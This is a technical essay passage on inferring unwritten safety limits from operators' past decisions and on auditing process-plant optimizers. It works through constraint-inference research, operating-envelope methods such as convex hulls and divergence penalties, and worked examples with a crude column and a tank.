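The controllers were less reliable than the formulas. In new surroundings, the five comparison methods broke the true rule in more than 85% of runs. The only exception was one method on a surface-wiping task, where it often got stuck at the start. Cho and colleagues' method broke the rule least often on every task, but still did so in 63% of runs when inserting a peg into a shallow hole. Many of these violations were slight, and the penalty let the controller accept some of them in exchange for more reward. Example runs that fully obeyed the inferred formulas broke the true rule only 8% of the time, averaged across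 the tasks. A plant could enforce such a formula more strictly than a penalty does. The comparison also favored the new method, because three of the five alternatives could only learn limits on the current state and action.

A real robot arm then used the inferred rule to insert a peg into holes tilted at three angles that were not in its training. It succeeded at all three, but Cho and colleagues don't report how many attempts failed. Each hole also took four hours of practice on the real robot, and a chemical plant could hardly let a controller practice like that.

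Requiring a formula to accept every demonstration would cause problems with real operators. At Texas City, operators habitually filled the tower past the level instrument's range, so a rule to keep the level within that range would have scored zero.

### What a plant would need to have recorded

All of these experiments used grids, mazes, robots or radiotherapy plans, and none used records from a process plant. To try constraint inference on the crude column, engineers would need the settings for each past decision and the prices and limits that applied at the time. Plants usually store the settings automatically but, as noted earlier, have less reason to keep the prices and limits.

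Missing context could produce a false limit. Suppose a feed pump was out of service for a month and the operators ran the column at low feed until it was repaired. If the records show the low feed but not the broken pump, and high feed would have been more profitable at that month's prices, the software may infer that high feed was unsafe. Someone who was there could quickly correct this, so it would make sense to show operators each inferred limit, and the days that support it, before entering it in the optimizer.

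## What inferred constraints get wrong

An inferred limit can fit every recorded decision and still be wrong. One reason is that good operators act before anything goes wrong, so their records show where they intervened, which may be some way short of the actual safety limit.

### The point of no return

In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions, constraint inference recovers the backward reachable tube, which contains every state from which failure is unavoidable, such as a car one meter from a tree and going too fast to stop or swerve. The tube differs from the failure set, which contains only the states in which the failure has already happened, such as a car touching the tree.

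The proof first shows that the rules "avoid the failure set F" and "avoid the tube B" permit exactly the same driving. B consists of F and states that lead inevitably to F, so a driver who stays out of either set also stays out of the other. Safe demonstrations therefore can't show which rule the driver had in mind.

The theorem itself concerns the first round of the two-player game between a controller and a constraint. It assumes that:

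- the expert maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness while never entering F, and so visits every state outside B at least occasionally;
- the constraint can be any function of the state;
- the training is exact, as if data and computing were unlimited.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. Train a controller with no constraint. The same bonus for randomness makes it visit every state sometimes, including those in B.
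2. Train a classifier to distinguish the controller's states from the expert's. The best possible classifier gives state s the score log(ρ_controller(s) / ρ_expert(s)), where ρ is how often each of them visits s.
3. Inside B the expert's frequency is zero, by the lemma, so the score is infinite. Outside B both frequencies are positive, so the score is finite.
4. The states with an infinite score, which the method marks as forbidden, are exactly B.

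If the first assumption fails and real operators never visit some safe state, the third step gives that state an infinite score too. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that full coverage is hard to guarantee in practice and suggest combining demonstrations from several tasks.

They tested the idea on two simulated cars that had to get around a circular obstacle. One car could change its speed and direction more than twice as sharply as the other. They trained the constraint for each car on about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals, and computed the correct tube separately. Each inferred region resembled the car's tube, with errors that they attribute to gaps in the demonstrations. The agile car's tube was barely larger than the obstacle. Earlier experiments commonly used agile systems, which may be why the difference had attracted little attention.

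### A tank with a slower valve

Chemical plants usually respond slowly to commands. Suppose a tank overflows at 10 m and its level rises by 0.5 m a minute until a valve acts. The valve acts 4 minutes after an operator gives the command, and the level rises 2 m in that time. The operators like to keep the tank full, so they sometimes wait until the level reaches 8 m to give the command, but never longer.

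Their records contain levels between 8 and 10 m only after somebody has given the command. While the valve is idle, the level never passes 8 m. Constraint inference would therefore give 8 m as the limit for an idle valve, which is correct for this tank and valve.

Now maintenance staff replace the valve with one that takes 8 minutes. The level rises 4 m in that time, so the operators must act by 6 m. The old inferred limit of 8 m has become unsafe, although the tank still overflows at 10 m.

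| Time the valve takes | Latest safe level for the command | Level the tank would need to hold if operators wait until 8 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 9.5 m | 8.5 m |
| 4 minutes | 8 m | 10 m |
| 8 minutes | 6 m | 12 m |

With a faster valve, the old limit is safe but wastes 1.5 m of the tank.

An optimizer could cause the same problem without any change to the valve. The highest safe level is 10 − rT metres, where r is the rise in metres per minute and T is the valve's delay in minutes. If the optimizer increases the feed so that the level rises by 1 m a minute, the original 4-minute valve also needs a limit of 6 m. Within minutes, a limit learned from years of operation at the old feed rate would be too high.

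Qadri and colleagues' own analysis of moving a constraint between systems is less alarming, because they assume that the new controller has a model of its own dynamics and plans ahead to stay out of the inferred region. Such a controller, treating 8 m as the maximum level and allowing for the 8 minutes its valve needs, would give the command at 4 m, which is 2 m lower than necessary but safe. The danger arises when someone enters 8 m as the level at which to start acting, as an engineer setting an alarm might well do.

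For future work, they suggest learning a constraint from several systems with different dynamics and keeping only the region forbidden in all of them. With the three valves above, that region would start at 9.5 m, much closer to the true 10 m. Few plants have three versions of the same tank, so it would be simpler to ask an operator what happens above 8 m, then record the overflow level, the valve's delay and the rate of rise separately so that the limit can change when any of them does.

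### What Dow's planners were trying to do

Constraint inference usually takes the operators' objective as known. A study at the Dow Chemical Company suggests that this is a bigger assumption than it sounds. In *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization*, Dixit, Gupta and colleagues (2026) started from known constraints and inferred the objective. They describe their study as the first to infer planners' objectives from real production plans in this way.

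The plant makes eight products on one production unit, always in the same order. A campaign is a run of batches of one product, and a cycle is a full round of campaigns. Planners decide how long each campaign lasts. Dixit and colleagues had 70 historical plans, each covering 200 time periods. They used 50 to fit the model and 20 to test it, and repeated this with five random splits.

An interview with a planner produced seven candidate objectives. One was the cost of holding inventory. Four penalized stock above or below its target range at the start or end of a campaign. The last two penalized cycles of unusual length and gaps in production. The software had to find a weight for each.

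It did so by minimizing the suboptimality loss. For a given set of weights, the loss on one historical plan is

(weighted cost of the planners' plan) − (weighted cost of the best feasible plan).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planner chose a plan with a holding cost of 10 and a shortage of 1 when another feasible plan had a holding cost of 6 and a shortage of 4. If only holding cost counted, the loss would be 4. If each unit of shortage counted twice as much as a unit of holding cost, the planner's plan would score 12 and the alternative 14, so the planner's choice would be the better one and the loss would be zero. The software proposes weights, searches for plans that would beat the planners' under those weights, and revises the weights, for up to 20 rounds. (It can't set all the weights to zero, which would make every plan optimal.)

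The weight on inventory cost came out as zero. Inventory cost was the only one of the seven that the company could readily express in money, so an engineer would probably have started with it. A model that minimized inventory cost alone predicted much lower stocks than the planners kept.

Dixit and colleagues turned the weights into 11 hypotheses and put them to an expert planner, who confirmed nine and rejected two.

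| Hypothesis | Planner's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Planners do not directly consider inventory holding costs | True |
| 2. Avoiding too little stock matters more than avoiding too much | True |
| 3. Stock at the end of a campaign gets more attention than at the start | False |
| 4. Consistent cycle lengths are important | True |
| 5. Planners strongly want to reduce downtime | True |
| 6. Planners carefully balance production gaps against stock targets | False |
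| 7. Planners focus more on the earlier periods of a plan | True |
| 8. Avoiding low stock matters more in the earlier periods | True |
| 9. Consistent cycle lengths matter more in the later periods | True |
| 10. Stock at the start of a campaign gets more attention than at the end | True |
| 11. Planners focus on some products more than others | True |

Nine out of 11 is encouraging, but it somewhat overstates how well the method worked. The tenth hypothesis, which came from a later model that allowed the weights to differ between four stretches of the plan, is the third one reversed, so it hardly counts as a separate success. Planners at most plants would probably agree with several others, such as wanting to avoid downtime. On the eleventh, the planner confirmed only that some products matter more, and nobody told the researchers whether the weights identified the right ones.

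The third hypothesis is the most instructive failure. Its model predicted stock levels better than the simpler models did, but it ranked the planners' priorities in reverse order.

The study by Dixit and colleagues shows that past decisions can reveal some of the planners' tacit judgment, and that an interview can catch some of the mistakes. It does not test whether software can recover a safety limit. The researchers wrote the scheduling constraints into the model from the start and credit this for its success with only 50 plans.

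A constraint inferred from planners' decisions may not be a real limit. Suppose an engineer had assumed that Dow's planners were minimizing inventory cost and had used the software to find the hidden constraint behind their high stocks. The software would presumably have returned a minimum stock level for each product. These levels would have looked like limits that the planners would not cross, although by the planner's account they were mostly a hedge against missed sales.

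Missing a real constraint can also lead to the wrong inferred objective. In a simulation in *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (Holani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a planner maximized total return from 15 products at three facilities but never made more than five products at any one facility. When the researchers left this rule out of the model, the software gave all three candidate objectives a weight of 1.00, although the planner cared about only one of them. When they included the rule as a candidate, the correct objective got a weight of 48.8 and the other two stayed at 1.00.

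*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) argues that constraint inference needs the task and the safety requirement to be separated in advance, but that real preferences are an unknown mixture of the two. One response is to infer constraints without knowing the objective. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023), which calls known rewards "often unrealistic", uses demonstrations from experts whose goals differed and were unknown. The method treats mixtures of safe demonstrations as safe.

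In the crude column example, suppose operators have run at feed and temperature increases of (0, 0), (20, 15) and (0, 25). An engineer could then accept (10, 20) without knowing any prices, because it lies halfway between the last two. That setting does satisfy the operators' rule, x + 2y ≤ 50. But the engineer would have to reject (20, 5), which has the same feed as (20, 15) and less heat, because no mixture of the three settings produces it. The approach also fails if one of the demonstrations was unsafe.

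### Unsafe habits

Scobee and Sastry acknowledge in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that their method needs demonstrations with no violations at all.

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested four constraint-inference methods on demonstrations by simulated robots in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the runs broke the true limit. As that share rose, the resulting controllers broke the limit significantly more often. Even the most robust method got much worse at 80%.

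Operators at Texas City overfilled the tower in about the same share of startups, so that case may be less extreme than it sounds. The benchmark was probably also easier than a real plant, because its violations came from random actions, which scatter. A habit repeats the same violation every time, so there is no statistical basis for software to treat it as an error.

Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) offer a partial remedy in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*. Someone sorts the demonstrations into groups and ranks the groups, so the method can learn from violations of differing severity without anyone comparing every pair of runs. They report that it infers constraints more accurately than existing methods.

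Finding someone who can do the ranking is difficult. The Texas City operators, who saw no danger in a high liquid level, might have ranked the worst startups among the best. An engineer could instead have used the pressure records to give the lowest rank to startups that probably opened the relief valves. This method works for harm that shows up the same day, but it would not have worked for the pipe at Richmond, where every instrument read the same on safe and unsafe days.

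### Habit or convenience mistaken for safety

Operators also avoid actions that are merely awkward. They might never change the furnace temperature in the last hour of a shift because they don't want to hand the next shift a column that is still settling. If such a change would have been profitable, constraint inference could classify it as forbidden.

Holani and colleagues describe a real case of this kind using over 9,000 Amazon delivery routes. Drivers tended to finish one zone before starting the next, even when this took longer. A method that accounted only for travel times and inferred strict limits might classify returning to a zone as forbidden, even though doing so breaks no safety rule.

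One answer is to treat each rule as a preference, with a reward that the model loses if it breaks the rule. The software estimates how large that reward must be to explain the decisions. The reward can also depend on circumstances. In a simulated staffing problem, the planner respected one worker's wish to avoid late shifts only when there were 25 or fewer shifts to fill in total. The software allowed for a possible preference for every worker and recovered the general pattern, though the values did not match exactly.

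Whether people give up a constraint when the stakes rise is not a reliable test of whether it is a convenience or a safety limit, because plants give up safety limits then too. Chevron's managers, for example, twice declined to replace the Richmond pipe. A low estimated penalty for breaking a rule means that people have been willing to break it, but doing so may still be unsafe.

Lack of effort can also look like a constraint. Dow's planner confirmed that planners care less about the later part of a plan, because demand will change and they will revise it anyway. A method that assumes every decision is nearly optimal would have to infer a constraint to explain why the planners passed up better options there. An engineer could avoid this by using only the part of each plan that the plant carried out.

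For the rest, there is no good substitute for asking the operators. An operator can explain in a sentence why nobody touches the furnace before a handover. If operators disagree about the reason, it seems wise to keep the limit until an engineer has checked it.

### Context that the data never recorded

As in the earlier example, a broken pump that is missing from the records can lead to a false inferred limit. Missing context can also hide a real limit, which is more dangerous.

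Suppose, with invented numbers, that operators run the crude column's furnace at up to 367 °C, but at no more than 350 °C when the crude comes from a tank that sometimes contains water. If the records don't include the source tank, the software infers a single limit of 367 °C from the many uneventful days at that temperature. The optimizer then applies that limit to all crude, including crude from the tank that sometimes contains water.

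Driving has the same problem. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference* notes that people keep farther from trucks and slow down on crowded roads. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the gap between cars during a highway merge as its example of a limit that depends on context. If trucks aren't labeled in the data, the smallest gap drivers leave behind cars will appear safe behind trucks too.

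At Dow, the sixth hypothesis probably failed for this reason. The planner said idling the plant is hardly ever worthwhile, so the penalty on production gaps should have been very large. But some historical plans contained short gaps, and the software could reproduce them only by keeping the penalty moderate. Dixit and colleagues don't know what caused the gaps and suggest that something outside the model may have. They raise a similar doubt about products for which the software put a heavy weight on avoiding low stock. Those products may be important, or the company may have repeatedly underestimated demand for them.

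Holani and colleagues' model can make a rule depend on any circumstance included in the data. A plant probably records which tank it is drawing from, though perhaps in a different system from the furnace temperatures. Joining the two would take some work, but an engineer first has to suspect that the tank matters. As the unexplained gaps at Dow suggest, the engineer could find out by listing the decisions that the inferred model explains worst and asking the people who made them what was happening that day.

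### Limits that nobody approached

In *Efficient Learning of Decision-Making Models*, Gupta and Zhang (2022) simulated a plant that had to buy electricity two days ahead under uncertain prices. Their software used five past decisions to infer the plant's minimum stock of product and how strongly its manager disliked risk. When the true minimum was 75 or 60, the software found it almost exactly. But when it was 40, the software returned 50 in all five repetitions, because other features of the problem had kept the stock from ever falling below 50.

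Any minimum up to 50 would have led to the same decisions, and the software happened to return the most cautious one. A method that selects the loosest limit consistent with the data could have returned a much lower minimum and predicted decisions just as well until conditions changed. The estimates of risk aversion had the same problem. For a very cautious manager with a true value of 7, the estimates ranged from about 5 to 23, because any manager with a value above roughly 5 bought all their electricity at the fixed price.

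More records of the same kind may slow the calculation without improving the inferred constraints. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) stresses that demonstrations need to be informative, because each one adds unknowns to the calculation in its method.

An operator's skill can make constraints harder to infer. *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) deals with robots that learn how objects can move, such as whether a part slides or turns on a hinge. A single demonstration is often consistent with both. People who know the task well also tend to move efficiently and touch little along the way, which gives the robot less to learn from. Likewise, an experienced operator who keeps the column well away from trouble may leave a poorer record of where trouble starts than a novice who often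 runs into it.

That robot resolves the ambiguity by making small exploratory movements chosen to tell the possibilities apart. A refinery would have to use a training simulator instead and choose the cases by the method of Qiu and colleagues. The simulator need not include the hidden damage, because the engineer is studying where the operators choose to stop. But these tests can only recover limits that the operators already know. If nobody knows that weeks of high vapor flow will shake the trays loose, the operators will run the simulated column at high vapor flow too.

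An engineer can check which inferred limits the records support by loosening each one a little, solving the past decisions again and seeing whether any of them change. In Gupta and Zhang's example, lowering the minimum stock from 50 to 40 would change nothing, so the engineer would know to get that limit from another source.

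## Keeping the optimizer close to past operation

If operators have never run the crude column near a limit, an engineer can't locate that limit from their records. The engineer can still keep the optimizer away from it by allowing only behavior that resembles what the plant has already done. The conditions in which a plant has run are its operating envelope. Staying inside the envelope gives some protection against limits that nobody can name, because nobody has to explain why the plant never went further.

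In *DeepThermal*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained a controller for coal-fired power plants on historical records and filtered simulations, and restricted how far it could explore. They deployed it at four large plants in China and report more efficient combustion.

### Familiar values in an unfamiliar combination

The simplest version keeps each variable within its past range and has the same weakness as separate written limits. In the worked example, suppose the column has run at feed and temperature increases of (0, 0), (20, 15) and (0, 25). At the first prices, the optimizer still picks (20, 20), which breaks the operators' rule. Both values are within their past ranges, but the column has never run at that combination.

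Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues (2022), in *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization*, show the same thing with wine. They trained a neural network to predict critics' scores from chemical measurements, then searched for the wine with the highest predicted score. The search returned a wine with high acidity and high pH, a combination that no wine in the data had. More acid normally means a lower pH.

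One way to catch this is to limit the Mahalanobis distance,

d(x) = √((x − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − m)),

where x is the full list of settings, m is the average of past settings and C records how they vary together. Suppose feed and temperature have a correlation of −0.9, because operators usually lower one when they raise the other. Raising the feed by 1.5 standard deviations and lowering the temperature by 1.5 gives a distance of 1.5. Raising both by 1.5 gives a distance of 6.7.

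### A corridor around past moves

Wu, Cao and Cao (2025), in *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes*, use what they call historical process constraints. Their process is a rotating drum that heats and moistens tobacco with steam and water. At each step, the predictive controller does the following:

1. It compares the drum's present state with a database of successful operation and finds the most similar past states.
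2. It averages the control moves that were made in those states, giving closer matches more weight. The result is u_ref.
3. It restricts its next move u to a corridor, u_ref − Δ ≤ u ≤ u_ref + Δ.

The width of the corridor is

Δ = max((α + β·c)·|u_ref|, δ),

where c is the controller's confidence in its model, from 0 to 1, and δ is a minimum width. If α is 5% and β is 10%, for example, the corridor is 5% either way when confidence is zero and 15% when it is complete.

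This confidence measures how precisely the data determine the model's parameters. A model might predict moisture precisely without accounting for wear on the drum, so the corridor can widen for reasons unrelated to any unwritten limit. Each control also has its own corridor, so the controller can still choose a new combination of settings. And the search always returns the nearest past states, even if all of them are far away.

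In the industrial test, Wu and colleagues replayed production data from 16 past batches, so the controller never ran the drum. At each moment the controller recommended a move and predicted its result, and the replay then continued with what had actually happened. They also simplified the corridor by setting it to within 10% of the move actually made at that moment, instead of searching for similar states.

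They scored quality with the process capability index, which is the distance from the average to the nearer specification limit, divided by three standard deviations. The predicted index was better than the historical one for furnace temperature, outlet moisture and outlet temperature. But this compares a model's predictions with real measurements, which also contain disturbances the model leaves out. The controller also appears to have treated the moisture of the incoming tobacco as a variable it could set. The test is therefore weak evidence of better control, and it can't show whether the corridor would have prevented any harm.

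### Tuning the operators' own procedure

Many batch plants follow a recipe, which is a fixed sequence of steps such as "ramp up the feed, then hold the temperature until the reaction finishes." Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, keep the sequence and let reinforcement learning choose only the numbers in it. At step c, the controller sets that step's number by a learned rule,

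Θ_c = π(s, Θ, c),

where s is the state of the reactor and Θ is the list of all the recipe's numbers.

They tested this on a simulated polymerization reactor. The recipe had three phases and 14 numbers, including the slope of the feed ramp, the reactor temperature and the total mass at which the first phase ends. They trained one controller to maximize product, one to minimize batch time and one to do both. Over 50 simulated batches, all three controllers finished batches more than an hour sooner on average than a fixed recipe with reasonable numbers, and none broke a limit.

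Controllers that set the feed and the cooling directly did much worse. Of the 288 that Brandner and Lucia trained, only 58 finished all 50 batches within the five hours allowed for each. The best of them broke a limit in 1.54% of states and was slower than the fixed recipe.

The experiment shows that a controller with fewer choices learns more easily to respect the limits it is given. It doesn't test unwritten limits, since the reward penalized violations of every limit that was counted. Brandner and Lucia based the recipe on the behavior of a predictive controller rather than getting it from operators.

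A real recipe could preserve some unwritten knowledge, particularly about the order of steps. For the mixing tank, the recipe might be "make descaler, rinse for Θ minutes, make bleach cleaner." The optimizer couldn't move or delete the rinse. But if its goal was to save time, it would shorten the rinse to the minimum allowed, which is zero if nobody has set one. Brandner and Lucia expect recipes to be safe within a range of parameters that experts have certified, so someone still has to specify those limits.

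### Mixing safe demonstrations

As mentioned earlier, *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* treats mixtures of safe demonstrations as safe. The method describes each policy π by a list f(π) of expected totals over a run, such as fuel burned or minutes spent close to flooding, with later steps counting for less. It assumes that every unwritten limit caps some weighted sum of these totals, φ·f(π) ≤ κ, where nobody needs to know the weights φ or the cap κ. Given k safe demonstrations, the optimizer may use any policy in the set

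S = {π : f(π) = λ₁f(π₁) + … + λₖf(πₖ), with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and λ₁ + … + λₖ = 1}.

This set is the convex hull of the demonstrations. The proof that it is safe takes one line. For any policy in S,

φ·f(π) = λ₁φ·f(π₁) + … + λₖφ·f(πₖ) ≤ λ₁κ + … + λₖκ = κ.

The demonstrations don't have to be optimal, only safe. The paper also proves that no larger set would be safe on the same evidence, because for any policy outside S, some possible limits fit all the demonstrations and forbid that policy.

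This method gives the strongest guarantee of the four, but it can allow very little improvement. In the worked example, the hull is a triangle with corners at the three settings the column has already used. Profit is linear, so its highest value in the triangle is always at a corner. The optimizer can therefore do no better than repeat the past setting that earns the most at today's prices. It could find a better setting only if profit curved so that a point between the corners earned more.

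The guarantee also depends on the choice of totals. Suppose a tank has safely received 10 liters a minute of acid with no bleach and, at other times, 10 liters a minute of bleach with no acid. If the totals are only the two flows, the hull includes 5 liters a minute of each at once, which produces chlorine. The proof doesn't cover this case, because the amount of chlorine is not a weighted sum of the two flows. The engineer could instead count the minutes with acid alone, with bleach alone and with both together. Every policy in the hull would then spend zero minutes with both, but the engineer would have to suspect that the combination matters to choose these totals.

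In a driving simulation, the method needed about 200 demonstrations to perform well at an intersection. When the software found no policy in the hull, it used a controller that stopped before the intersection. Every policy it found in the hull was safe. The method also stayed safe when the other drivers became more aggressive, but copying the demonstrators' behavior did not. The totals included crashes and leaving the road, so the limits covered what happened to the car as well as how it was driven.

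### Penalizing distance from a trusted policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, let the optimizer leave familiar behavior but charge it for doing so. They assume that the written objective and the true one have a correlation r, above zero, in the states and actions that a trusted policy produces. Let G_written and G_true be the improvements over the trusted policy, each in standard deviations of that objective under the trusted policy. They prove that

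G_true ≥ (G_written − √((1 − r²)·D)) / r.

D is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how much the new policy changes the share of time spent in each state-action pair. Each pair contributes the squared difference between its new and old shares, divided by its old share, and D is the sum of these contributions.

The proof uses the part of the written objective that the true one does not explain. Under the trusted policy, this part has mean zero and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the shares can raise its mean by at most its standard deviation times √D. Any further rise in the written objective must come from a rise in the true one.

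Suppose that in the column whose trays slowly shake loose when the vapor flow stays above 95, the old controller kept the flow above 95 for 1% of the time and the new one does so for 50%. A check on past ranges would allow this because the flow has been above 95 before. If we count only the time above and below 95, D is 0.49²/0.01 + 0.49²/0.99, or about 24. If r is 0.8, the written objective would have to rise by about three standard deviations before the theorem ruled out a net loss.

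In a plant, r depends on damage nobody has measured. If operators never crossed a limit, their data doesn't show the harm beyond it, and r may look close to 1, which would make the penalty in the formula almost disappear. The plant is then protected by a separate condition of the theorem, which requires that the new policy never enter a state or take an action that the trusted policy never did. In the experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues estimated the divergence with a neural network and capped the divergence's effect on the reward to keep training stable. With that cap, a large enough profit could outweigh the penalty for entering a new state or taking a new action.

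They also prove that penalizing only differences in actions can't give a similar guarantee, however strong the penalty is. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, one policy usually gave only slightly less insulin than the trusted controller, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. Keeping control moves close to past ones may have the same weakness. Running a furnace a few degrees hotter is a small change each hour, but the extra carbon builds up in its tubes over months.

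### What closeness costs

Laidlaw and colleagues measured the trade-off in several simulations by varying the strength of the penalty. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs. Higher values (closer to zero) are better. In the traffic simulation, the written objective was average speed. In the pandemic simulation, it left out the political damage from restrictions, and in the glucose simulation, it prioritized reducing the cost of insulin.

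| Penalty strength | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599.0 |
| 0.01 | −59.1 | −27.2 | −164.0 |
| 0.02 | −58.2 | −11.2 | −127.0 |
| 0.05 | −54.4 | −11.7 | −93.3 |
| 0.1 | −1.4 | −12.0 | −55.2 |
| 0.2 | −1.2 | −12.2 | −47.5 |
| 0.5 | −1.4 | −12.3 | −50.9 |
| 1 | −1.9 | −12.2 | −113.3 |
| Trusted policy | −2.3 | −12.3 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the true objective | −0.9 | −2.7 | −43.4 |

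At the best penalty, the controllers achieved about 85% of the available improvement over the trusted policy in the traffic and glucose simulations, but only 11% in the pandemic one. In traffic, a penalty that was too weak hurt performance far more than one that was too strong, and the unpenalized controller blocked a highway on-ramp to keep the main road moving. The glucose result at the strongest penalty is odd, because a controller held that close to the trusted policy should perform about as well as that policy. The training may have been unstable.

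A plant's engineers couldn't choose the penalty from such a table, because finding the best row requires the true reward, which they don't have.

Shi and colleagues compared ways of keeping an optimizer close to its data on seven mathematical test functions. They measured how much of the gap between the unrestricted result and the true optimum each method closed. Staying within the convex hull of the data closed 44% on average, a limit on Mahalanobis distance closed 46%, and a limit on the distance to the nearest data point closed 58%. An isolation forest, which flags points that a few random splits can separate from the rest, did best at 73%. Staying close improved the result in these tests because the unrestricted optimizer was exploiting errors in its model. But the researchers had centered the data on the true optimum, so staying near the data also meant staying near the right answer,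 which few plants can count on.

Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, replayed a year of records from the cooling plant of the Frontier supercomputer. They estimated that small setpoint changes, restricted only by physical limits, could have saved 126.8 MWh. The estimate fell to 13.4 MWh after they removed changes that went outside the usual range of the data, saved too little to matter or came too soon after another change. They applied these filters together, so it is unknown how much staying within the usual range would reduce the savings on its own. They also checked each quantity separately, so some of the remaining changes may combine values that had not occurred together before.

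### When the plant changes but the settings don't

A setting that was safe last year may be unsafe with different feed, such as wetter crude. *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* (2021) therefore builds the hull from both past decisions and their circumstances. Suppose operators have run the furnace at up to 367 °C with dry crude and up to 350 °C with crude containing 2% water. The hull then allows up to 358.5 °C at 1% water and no temperature at 3%. According to the paper, adding circumstances can leave too little data, in which case the hull may have to cover decisions alone.

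The optimizer also needs a rule for when no familiar setting meets the limits. *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)* (2026) keeps the optimizer inside the hull and lets it break a learned limit at a penalty. On a refinery column, it would be safer to return control to the operators, as the DeepMind and Trane cooling trials did.

Staying close to past operation does not help if nobody records the circumstance that changed. At Richmond, a hull based on temperatures and flows would have treated the same settings as equally safe before and after the refinery retired its hydrogen sulfide equipment. It also does not help where past operation was unsafe, as at Texas City.

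The operating envelope can also drift if engineers add each year's data to the record so that it reflects the current plant, because the new data will include the conditions the optimizer has just moved the plant into. The temperature of the gas oil at Richmond rose by an average of 5.5 °F a year for ten years. A rule that allowed up to 10 °F above the previous year's temperature could have permitted the whole rise. It would be safer to add new conditions to the record only after inspectors have checked the equipment that ran under them.

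## Auditing an optimizer for missing constraints

An audit can find many of an optimizer's missing constraints before plant operation exposes them, but it cannot prove that the list of constraints is complete, because nobody can check it against unknown limits. The checks below are in the order a plant would run them, starting with those that need only a computer and some of the operators' time.

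Most of the examples use the crude column from earlier. Profit is 100x + 40y, where x is the increase in feed and y is the increase in furnace temperature. The written limits are x ≤ 20, y ≤ 30 and x + y ≤ 40. The operators' unwritten rule is x + 2y ≤ 50.

### Question the apparent gain

Before anyone connects the optimizer to the plant, engineers can run it on past days. They give it each day's prices, feed and limits, then compare its proposal with what the operators did. They should calculate both profits with the optimizer's model, since comparing a predicted profit with a measured one would count the model's errors as a gain. On the column, the operators ran at (20, 15) for a profit of 2,600, and the optimizer proposes (20, 20) for a profit of 2,800. By the earlier proof, any allowed setting that earns more than the best safe one breaks a missing limit. The engineers don't know which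 setting is the best safe one, so the extra 200 could be a real gain, but they should ask the operators why they didn't run at (20, 20).

The pattern over many days suggests where engineers should ask first. Operators who overlook a saving will probably miss it on some days and catch it on others. An unwritten limit holds back every shift in the same direction and, at the same prices, by about the same amount. A physical difficulty, such as working two valves at once at ENEOS Materials, has the same effect, so the engineers need the operators' explanation as well as the data.

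Engineers can add a past operating setting to the optimizer as an extra constraint and solve again. If the solver finds no solution, the list of constraints conflicts with how the plant has been running, and one or the other needs correcting. If it finds a solution, the drop in profit is the amount the operators gave up by using that setting. *OptiChat* (2025) lets people do this in ordinary language, using a language model to turn a user's counterexample into new constraints. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) describes a user asking why Programming Fundamentals isn't in the fourth semester of a degree plan. The software adds a constraint that puts it there and compares the two plans. Tools like these explain the optimizer to the user and can refer only to constraints in the model, so in an audit the operators have to supply the explanation.

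When a process has dozens of settings, a statistical comparison of the optimizer's solutions with past operation can show which relationships between variables the optimizer has changed. Ashraf, Dua and Debnath (2025), in *Domain Consistent Industrial Decarbonisation of Global Coal Power Plants*, made this comparison for a 660 MW plant where steam pressure, air flow and power output normally rise and fall together. They scaled each variable from 0 to 1 and measured the distance between the distributions of steam pressure and air flow, which was 0.13 in past operation and 30.2 in the optimizer's solutions. For steam pressure and power, the distance rose from 0.05 to 3.3. They judged these solutions mathematically feasible but impossible to implement. They then required related variables to stay within a set tolerance of each other, tried the new solutions on the plant, and reported an average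 efficiency gain of 0.64 percentage points.

Comparing the overall spread of each variable ignores which values occurred together, so an optimizer that paired high pressure with low air flow as often as the reverse could get a perfect score. An audit could instead use the Mahalanobis distance described earlier, which would detect this.

Engineers should also sort the past days by how far the optimizer moved the settings, because when the objective is nearly flat, a large violation can produce only a tiny gain. The check will still miss any limit that was inactive at past prices, such as the earlier variant y ≤ 25.

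### Give experts plans to reject

Modeling to generate alternatives searches for plans that are nearly as good as the optimum but very different from it. This gives experts several chances to notice that something is wrong, instead of the one chance that a single proposal gives them. Brill argued in 1979, in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning*, that omitted considerations can put the best plan in a region that the model treats as inferior. Brill, Chang and Hopkins set out the method in 1982 in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, which notes that important issues may be "unknown, or unrevealed by decisionmakers", a description that fits unwritten constraints well.

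A common version works like this:

1. Solve the usual problem to find the highest profit.
2. Turn profit into a constraint, so that every plan must earn at least, say, 90% of that figure.
3. Choose one setting, or a weighted sum of several, and find the allowed plans that make it as high and as low as possible.
4. Repeat with other settings, then show the plans to people who know the plant.

On the column, varying the temperature gives two new plans.

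| Plan | Feed increase x | Temperature increase y | Profit | x + 2y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most profitable | 20 | 20 | 2,800 | 60 |
| Lowest temperature | 20 | 13 | 2,520 | 46 |
| Highest temperature | 15.3 | 24.7 | 2,520 | 64.7 |

The operators would accept only the second plan. When they explained why, the engineers would learn that heat is the problem and that reducing the feed by this amount doesn't offset it.

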